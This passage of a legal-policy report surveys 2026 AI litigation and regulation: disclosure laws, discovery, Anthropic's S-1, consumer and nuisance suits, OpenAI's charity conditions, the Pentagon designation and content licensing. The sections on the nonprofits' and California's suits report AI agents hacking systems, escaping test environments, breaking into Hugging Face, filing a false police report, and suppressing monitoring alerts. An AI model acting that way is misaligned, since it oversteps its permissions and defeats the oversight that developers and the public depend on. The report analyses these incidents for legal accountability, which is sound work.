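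On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified its own precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

Precedent is mixed on whether forced disclosure is a taking of property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found a possible taking only where a company had given the government its data while the law promised confidentiality, and California made xAI no such promise. But in 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made cigarette makers reveal the ingredients of each brand. AB 2013 requires much less detail than that law did. The secrecy objection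 is weak for a summary as general as OpenAI's, because rivals learn nothing from being told that OpenAI uses public material.

The First Amendment dispute is over how strictly a court should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied a more lenient test. He reasoned, in passages reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the information helps people decide whether to use a model.

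xAI's strongest precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by its sister company. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled hate speech, because it forced them to state opinions on controversial subjects. California has the better argument against xAI, because whether a company bought a dataset is a question of fact. In Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on*, a group of consumer and child-safety organisations argues that disclosure would help companies, which already face lawsuits over AI hiring tools and cannot judge their own exposure without knowing something about the data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that without disclosure, a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems.

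The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so developers must still publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Her question exposes the weakness in the state's position. California defends the law by stressing how little it requires, but a version useful to safety evaluators would require far more, which would strengthen the secrecy objection.

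LawAI, a research institute, expects the ruling to influence how courts judge other AI transparency laws. A safety law that makes a company publish its assessment of a model's dangers requires something closer to an opinion than AB 2013 does. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would probably raise fewer objections on both grounds.

### What discovery costs the users

Copyright plaintiffs have obtained far more information than any summary contains. In September 2026 the court unsealed internal OpenAI messages in the *New York Times* case, including one in which the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were "largely substitutive". *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the same records bear on how OpenAI accessed paywalled articles. These records are useful evidence about market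 harm. The publishers had no reason to ask about weapons, and a judge would probably have refused such questions as irrelevant to their claims.

The litigation also reduced the privacy of ChatGPT's users. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it, but now it had to keep conversations that people believed were gone, including any about their health or marriages. The order covered ordinary accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. One user asked to intervene on behalf of people like himself, and Wang refused. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, though it had to keep what it had already saved.

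The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million, from which OpenAI removed identifying details. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов (2026), writing for a Ukrainian news site in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the publishers say OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations. If so, Wang's order may have exposed users to more risk than the case required, because the parties could have answered many of the same questions from the existing sample.

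Twenty million real conversations would be useful to a safety researcher studying how often people ask for help with cyberattacks, or how often the safeguards fail. The publishers' lawyers used them to count copied articles. The publishers can't share them for safety research because they received them only for the lawsuit.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the statement gets an important fact wrong or misleadingly omits one, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over their predictions, but this protection doesn't cover first public share sales.

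Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and devoted 90 pages to risk (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

The most specific safety information came in two amendments. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On November 10, it reported in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold.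 It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. By November, it had added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction, but someone who read only the safety documentation would not have learned of the threshold decision.

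Section 11 probably made the statement more careful, but Anthropic might have made it anyway, since it had promised to publish more on the subject soon. Investors also had little to check it against, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen more, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing the forecasts. METR calculated from Anthropic's confidential August risk report that progress was already running at 1.97 times the normal pace, against a threshold of 2, though most of the researchers involved doubted that the company had crossed that threshold by mid-July.

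Warnings in a prospectus also protect the company, because an investor cannot easily sue over a risk that it described. Its lawyers therefore include nearly every risk, and readers struggle to tell serious warnings from routine ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to look like a normal company. He also reads the filing as a plan to profit from AI that improves itself, which would mean that shareholders benefit when Anthropic reaches a threshold that should worry safety evaluators.

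Investors can recover damages only if the shares lose value, so Section 11 is a poor tool against a company that hides a danger and prospers. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic must now publish regular reports, but shareholders have less power to challenge omissions in them than under Section 11. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A developer that never sells shares to the public does not have to file such reports.

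## Consumer, charity and procurement law turned on AI companies

Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had reached its safety threshold. Two days later, four nonprofits quoted the filing in a lawsuit asking a judge to stop Anthropic and four competitors from building more advanced models. One reason they gave was Anthropic's warning in it that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

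Copyright and disclosure law mostly affect a model's training data or its paperwork. Plaintiffs and governments are now applying three other bodies of law to decisions about the models themselves. Plaintiffs are using consumer protection law to try to halt development, two attorneys general used charity law to influence when OpenAI may release a model, and the Pentagon used procurement law against a developer that wanted to limit military use of its model.

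### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. They want a judge to stop all five defendants from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

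The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Each of the three words is a separate ground for suing. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff borrow almost any other law, including one that gives private people no right to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

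- building AI that goes on to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks, or anything smarter
- putting powerful models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- using models that break into other people's computers
- using models that their own developers may be unable to contain

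The plaintiffs also call this conduct a *public nuisance*, which in California means something that harms health, or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and affects a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. The nonprofits may hope to avoid that requirement by pleading the nuisance as an unfair business practice.

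Their evidence comes from recent incidents and from statements by the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.

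These statements help to prove that the companies knew of the danger, which matters in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. In that case the lead was already on the walls. A judge can also stop a nuisance that has not happened yet, but usually only if the harm is probable, and Amodei's 25% estimate falls short of that. Courts developed this rule for things like factories and slaughterhouses, and it gives a judge little guidance on a less likely harm that could kill everyone.

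### How the companies are likely to defend themselves

The first dispute will probably be over standing, the right to bring the case. Anyone could once sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Some lawyers abused this by suing small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations and collecting settlements. Since voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Groups that campaign on AI safety have a good chance of meeting it, but they will have to show what resources they diverted because of each company's conduct.

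The companies may also invoke the First Amendment, arguing that a model is expression and that an order against building one would be censorship in advance. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow has argued that OpenAI cannot use this defence to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Second Circuit reasoned in the DVD case that lawmakers may regulate what code does, which would support an order against letting agents hack strangers' computers. That reasoning gives less support to a ban on developing artificial general intelligence, because the ban would forbid a model before anyone knew what it would do.

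The most serious obstacle is the judge's reluctance. California courts can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to do a regulator's job. An appeals court refused to police nursing home staffing levels for this reason in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007). An order to stop frontier development would be far harder to supervise, because the judge would have to decide which models count as frontier models, who should test them, and what evidence would be enough to lift the order.

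The companies can also make the weaker argument that California's legislature has already considered frontier AI and chose to require transparency in SB 53. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the Unfair Competition Law cannot forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted, but the legislature's silence does not count as permission, and requiring companies to publish a safety plan does not give them permission to build anything.

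A complete freeze therefore looks unlikely. An order to isolate models during testing and report escapes would be much easier to write and enforce, and would be based on incidents that have already happened.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a narrower case against OpenAI alone, over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. He relies on the same two laws, but as a public prosecutor he does not have to show that he lost money, and California law expressly lets public officers sue to end a public nuisance.

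The deception claim is the simplest. Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. He doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on its statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed and missed weeks of signs that they had escaped. OpenAI could reply that its promises described general policies and did not guarantee that every test would be contained.

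The nuisance claim is less certain, because the July attack was on one company and a public nuisance must affect many people. Bonta argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer is at risk. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to judge from that number how serious the incidents were. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The lawsuit gives him a stronger way to get the records, because a judge can enforce discovery.

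Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

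The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, a defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But in a 1973 case the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom a company had made false statements. By that count, if OpenAI misled one million Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

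OpenAI objects that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also points to the technical report it published, an independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Other companies' failures are not a defence, but the improvements may matter more, because a judge is less likely to order changes that a company has already made. However, Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

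### Florida's request and the other state suits

Florida was the first state to ask for limits on new models. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. He also brought claims including negligence and public nuisance. The state can seek up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The complaint mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including children.

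On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders had in effect endorsed such an order by calling for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

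The argument is clever, but a company can want a rule that binds the whole industry without wanting one that binds only itself. OpenAI made this distinction when it said it would work with Florida on policies for every developer. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The pause makes an emergency order seem less urgent, though OpenAI could resume training at any time. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

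In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody has a test that would prove this, so the order as written might in effect ban self-improving models altogether. The remedy is also only loosely connected to the harm. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to hurt himself without being able to improve itself, and stopping research on the next model would not make the current one safer.

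### The charity conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general supervise charities because the people a charity is meant to help usually cannot do so. In OpenAI's case, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware attorney general represents "all of humanity". California supervises charitable assets held in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

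This gave both states leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. After pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, it agreed to put the business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025, Bonta signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. The table lists the main conditions.

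| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Both |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Both |
| Approval right | A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | California |
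| Separate directors | Within a year, two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board | Both |
| Advance notice | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its power to appoint directors | California |
| Reporting | The company must publish a yearly report on its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general every quarter | California |

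These terms constrain how a frontier developer is run more than anything a copyright owner has won. Excluding shareholders' interests from safety decisions is especially unusual, because directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance profit against the company's public purpose.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The testimony is reported in a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. It partly rebuts a criticism by Public Citizen's Robert Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not explained when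 or why the committee asked for the delays.

The July break-in exposed a weakness in the terms. The models escaped during testing, so a power to halt releases would have come too late. The committee can also require safeguards during development, but it has to know about a problem first. Not For Private Gain argues that the conditions cover the kind of decisions OpenAI's employees made before the attack, such as whether to stop a test after suspicious activity. That reads too much into the agreement, because the rule about considering only the mission binds directors, and OpenAI's incident responders were the ones who advised in late June that stopping the test "was not required".

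The public also does not know what the committee may approve, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. In September, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

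The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board can give up. Under the agreement, California must be warned about a change of control and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review it, but the state has no explicit veto. The agreement sends disputes to a San Francisco court, where Bonta could sue to enforce it. He listed only the unfair competition and nuisance laws on the cover of his November complaint, perhaps because they carry penalties and do not require him to prove what directors were thinking. Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement because only the state and OpenAI are parties to it.

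Charity law gives attorneys general this kind of leverage only over a developer that started as a charity. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not. Even with OpenAI, the leverage was greatest before the restructuring went through.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon has used procurement law against an AI company that sought limits on the use of its models. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government contracts.

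The designation rests on two statutes that Congress wrote to protect government systems from sabotage and spying. Congress passed the first in 2010 and the second in 2018, when lawmakers were worried about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei. Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
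|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Heads of the Defense Department and the military services | Head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Where the risk comes from | "An adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may do so |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
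| Result | Unconstitutional, August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The wording of the 2018 statute may have helped the government there, because it requires only a person who might tamper with a product, not an adversary. An American company is hard to call an adversary for negotiating over a contract.

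Despite winning in California, Anthropic remains designated under the other statute. On October 13 it asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The courts' disagreement makes Supreme Court review more likely, but the two rulings concern different statutes, so the justices could find no conflict between them.

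The government is reasonably concerned that a developer who disapproves of an operation could change or withdraw a model that a commander depends on. But this is true of almost any software that the seller can update, so the argument would let the government blacklist nearly every modern supplier. The Pentagon could also have protected itself by buying a model from someone else. The older statute requires it to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and declining to buy from the company is an obvious alternative. A designation goes further because it also lets the government tell its contractors not to use the company for covered work.

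The nonprofits and the states invoked older laws to make developers more careful, but in this case the government invoked a law against sabotage because Anthropic insisted on limits. Neither statute stops Anthropic from building or selling Claude, but other developers can see what they risk by refusing the military a use they consider dangerous. The designation also bears on the charity conditions, since Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed its own contract with the Pentagon.

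Private plaintiffs have also sued over restraint. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They claim that a collective slowdown restrains competition and could harm paying customers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their claim stretches the law less than the designation did, because antitrust law has always disfavored agreements between competitors to produce less. A central question will be whether the companies made an agreement or just separately said that slowing down would be wise.

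Developers face suits both for going ahead with AI development and for slowing it down together. A court order like the one Florida wants would ease the second problem, since a company that slows down on a judge's order is not conspiring with its rivals.

### Why the major questions doctrine limits agencies more than plaintiffs

A federal agency that tried to halt frontier development under an old statute would face the *major questions doctrine*, which does not constrain Public Citizen. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague or general words.

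The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had read the Clean Air Act as letting it push the country's electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The justices were suspicious because the agency had found this sweeping power in a little-used provision, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), they applied the doctrine to a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

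If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power over "unfair" business practices to stop a training run, the developer would cite all three rulings. The Pentagon's designation is less vulnerable to those rulings, because Congress expressly allowed agencies to exclude a risky supplier and the Pentagon excluded one company, not an industry.

Public Citizen's claim depends on nearly the same words as the FTC's power, but the doctrine does not apply in the same way. The doctrine limits the power an agency can claim Congress gave it. A private plaintiff claims no such power and asks a judge to interpret a law, which is a judge's ordinary job. California's legislature gave that job directly to the state's courts, and federal rules about federal agencies do not control how those courts read a state statute. The same is true when a state attorney general sues under state law.

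It is odd that four nonprofits can ask a single judge to stop frontier development under a general ban on unfair competition, when an expert agency needs clear permission to do so. The judge can decline such a case, which addresses some of the concerns behind requiring that permission, but this safeguard depends on the judge.

Federal legislation could also block the state-law suits against AI companies. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court dismissed several states' claim against power companies over greenhouse gases, which relied on judge-made federal nuisance law. The Court reasoned that Congress had given the job of regulating those emissions to the EPA, even though the agency had not yet set limits for existing plants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it restricted how the EPA could do that job. The 2011 ruling left open whether nuisance claims under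 state law, which the AI suits rely on, could survive. If Congress passes the Senate draft that would override state AI laws, developers will argue that these suits must end too.

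## Who gains when copyright and contract control AI inputs

Public Citizen and the state attorneys general want judges to change what AI companies do, but most copyright owners want money, and many AI companies now pay them. The licences between copyright owners and AI companies are a good place to look for capture. Large publishers and platforms collect most of the disclosed money, and a handful of AI companies do most of the reported buying. Those companies also use contracts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and copyright to remove leaked code from the internet.

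### What a licence costs

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, keeps a list of publicly reported deals between AI companies and content owners. The list had 91 entries in June 2026, according to *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) in his newsletter, Media and the Machine, and 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). OpenAI had signed 24 of the 91, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. Quartz (2026) gathered the reported prices of some of the largest deals.

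| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| Wiley | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million under a second deal |

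Meta has since agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. It has also signed a licensing deal with the magazine publisher Condé Nast, as Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Some copyright owners both sue AI companies and license work to them. *The New York Times* licenses its articles to Amazon while it sues OpenAI, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

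Most prices for data deals remain secret. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) found 73 public deals, only 16 of which had a published price (*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*). Those 16 totaled about $677 million, less than half of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the *Bartz* settlement. The total for all deals is probably much higher. Kelly quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there are 50 to 100 private deals for every public one.

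Anthropic relied on fair use for longer than its rivals. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Anthropic's first known licence with a news publisher came just before the November 2026 midterm elections, when it paid the Associated Press for polling data to use in Claude's answers. Kelly sees the same shift towards buying current information across the market. Nearly all the deals announced in 2024 included training, but he now counts training as the emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals. If publishers increasingly sell live access, their licences will put a price on answering questions about the news and have less effect on the next training run.

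### How much reaches authors

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the people who created the material. Kazlauskas runs a start-up that pools personal data for sale, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but Jia and colleagues similarly found that only six of the 73 deals they examined mentioned sharing revenue with creators. Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

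Some creators do better. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of its AI revenue because their unions bargained for it. HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 a title and paid half of that to each author who agreed, though the Authors Guild objected that half was far too much for the publisher to keep. Cambridge University Press asked some 17,000 authors for permission and offered them a royalty, as Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) describes, and most of those who replied or had been contacted by early 2025 had agreed. Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors to expect less than $100 per title for each licence, according to The Banner.

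Small sums per author can still add up to a useful income for a publisher. Wiley, which publishes academic journals, earned $49 million from AI in its 2026 financial year, about 3% of its revenue, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’*. Smaller publishers often get nothing. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of an independent men's magazine, calls the News Corp deal an exception that the rest of the industry has mistaken for a baseline.

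The Anthropic settlement spread its money more widely than most licences do. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. Owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, which leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work. By default, a publisher that still holds the rights takes half. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement's list and could receive about $21 million, while an author with one of those books would get about $1,560.

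The rule that only registered books qualified also hurt authors who had depended on their publishers to register them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a writer whose publisher failed to register three of her books. She gets nothing for those, and the publisher will take half the payment for the two it did register. Appeals, most of them by lawyers who want a share of the fees, may delay the payments.

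### Whether licence fees protect the largest AI companies

A flat licence fee is the same however many customers a developer has. Suppose a set of licences costs $100 million a year. A company with 50 million paying customers has to recover $2 a year from each, and a start-up with 50,000 has to recover $2,000. Legal fees work the same way.

Carrier and Slater (2025) argue in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that compulsory licensing would entrench the companies it was supposed to restrain. Developers would have to pay for millions of separate negotiations as well as the licensing fees, according to Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan in *Generative AI*. Newcomers lack the 40 million books Google has already scanned and the user posts that Google and Meta can train on under their terms of service.

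The price of book licences could be a large barrier to entry. At the HarperCollins rate, a licence for the 482,000 works in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion, several times the cost of developing a leading model. A bulk buyer would surely pay less, but most start-ups could not afford even a tenth of that sum.

Carrier and Slater also doubt that authors would gain much. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator became famous, and it had trained the model on more than two billion images. Giving the artists the whole company would have amounted to a single payment of about 50 cents an image. Slater used to work on information policy at Google, which would benefit from a ruling that training needs no licence. But his argument implies that Google would also cope better than its smaller rivals if training did need one.

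The reply is that free copying subsidizes AI companies. They pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and if they pay nothing for text, the people who wrote it bear part of the cost of the product. Jia and colleagues make a version of this argument, and add that creators who receive nothing will eventually supply less. The subsidy is in principle open to every developer, but as Daryl Lim says in PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide*, only a handful of companies can train at this scale, and so they collect most of the subsidy's value.

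Who gains depends heavily on how owners charge. Flat fees favour large developers, whereas a percentage of revenue would take the most from the companies that earn the most and almost nothing from a university. People Inc., another magazine publisher, describes its deal with Meta as flat-price, "all-you-can-eat" access, and most of the largest disclosed deals are also for fixed sums. The alternatives are new. The British newspaper group Reach charges Amazon according to use. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to sign a collective licence that divides money among publishers by how much of their content an AI product uses, according to Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. ProRata, an AI search start-up, promises publishers half its revenue, but as far as Kelly knows it has not yet paid them.

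Collective licences could also help those left out of direct deals. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators cannot reach the market. Her agency is preparing a licence for training AI on text. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* notes that such licences remain rare in the European Union. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) opposes both a blanket fair use exemption and compulsory licensing, and favours separate rules for each kind of use. This approach makes economic sense, but a start-up would need a lawyer to work out which rule applied to it.

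### Ross Intelligence

Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, in May 2020. That December, Ross announced that it would close, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, which it said had also prevented it from raising more money. It stopped operating in January 2021, though no judge had ordered it to stop selling its product. Ross lost its appeal in September 2026, but even a win would have come more than five and a half years after it closed.

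Ross's account of its own failure is not neutral, and start-ups often fail for several reasons. The lawsuit was not frivolous, since Ross lost in both courts. But Anthropic copied on a far larger scale and had enough money to pay for it and keep growing. The companies' different outcomes owe more to their finances than to the seriousness of their conduct.

Stout and colleagues explain that Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence because it did not want to help a potential competitor. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes one traditional justification for fair use, which is that it permits valuable uses that an owner is unlikely to license. The growing market in news licences weakens that justification for chatbots. The justification remains strong where the owner and the developer sell rival products, but judges have been least willing to accept the defence in those cases.

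### Closing the web to crawlers

A website can turn AI companies away without suing anyone. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by Shayne Longpre's Data Provenance Initiative, measured how quickly sites began to do this. It examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within a year, robots.txt files had fully closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used public dataset, and about 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

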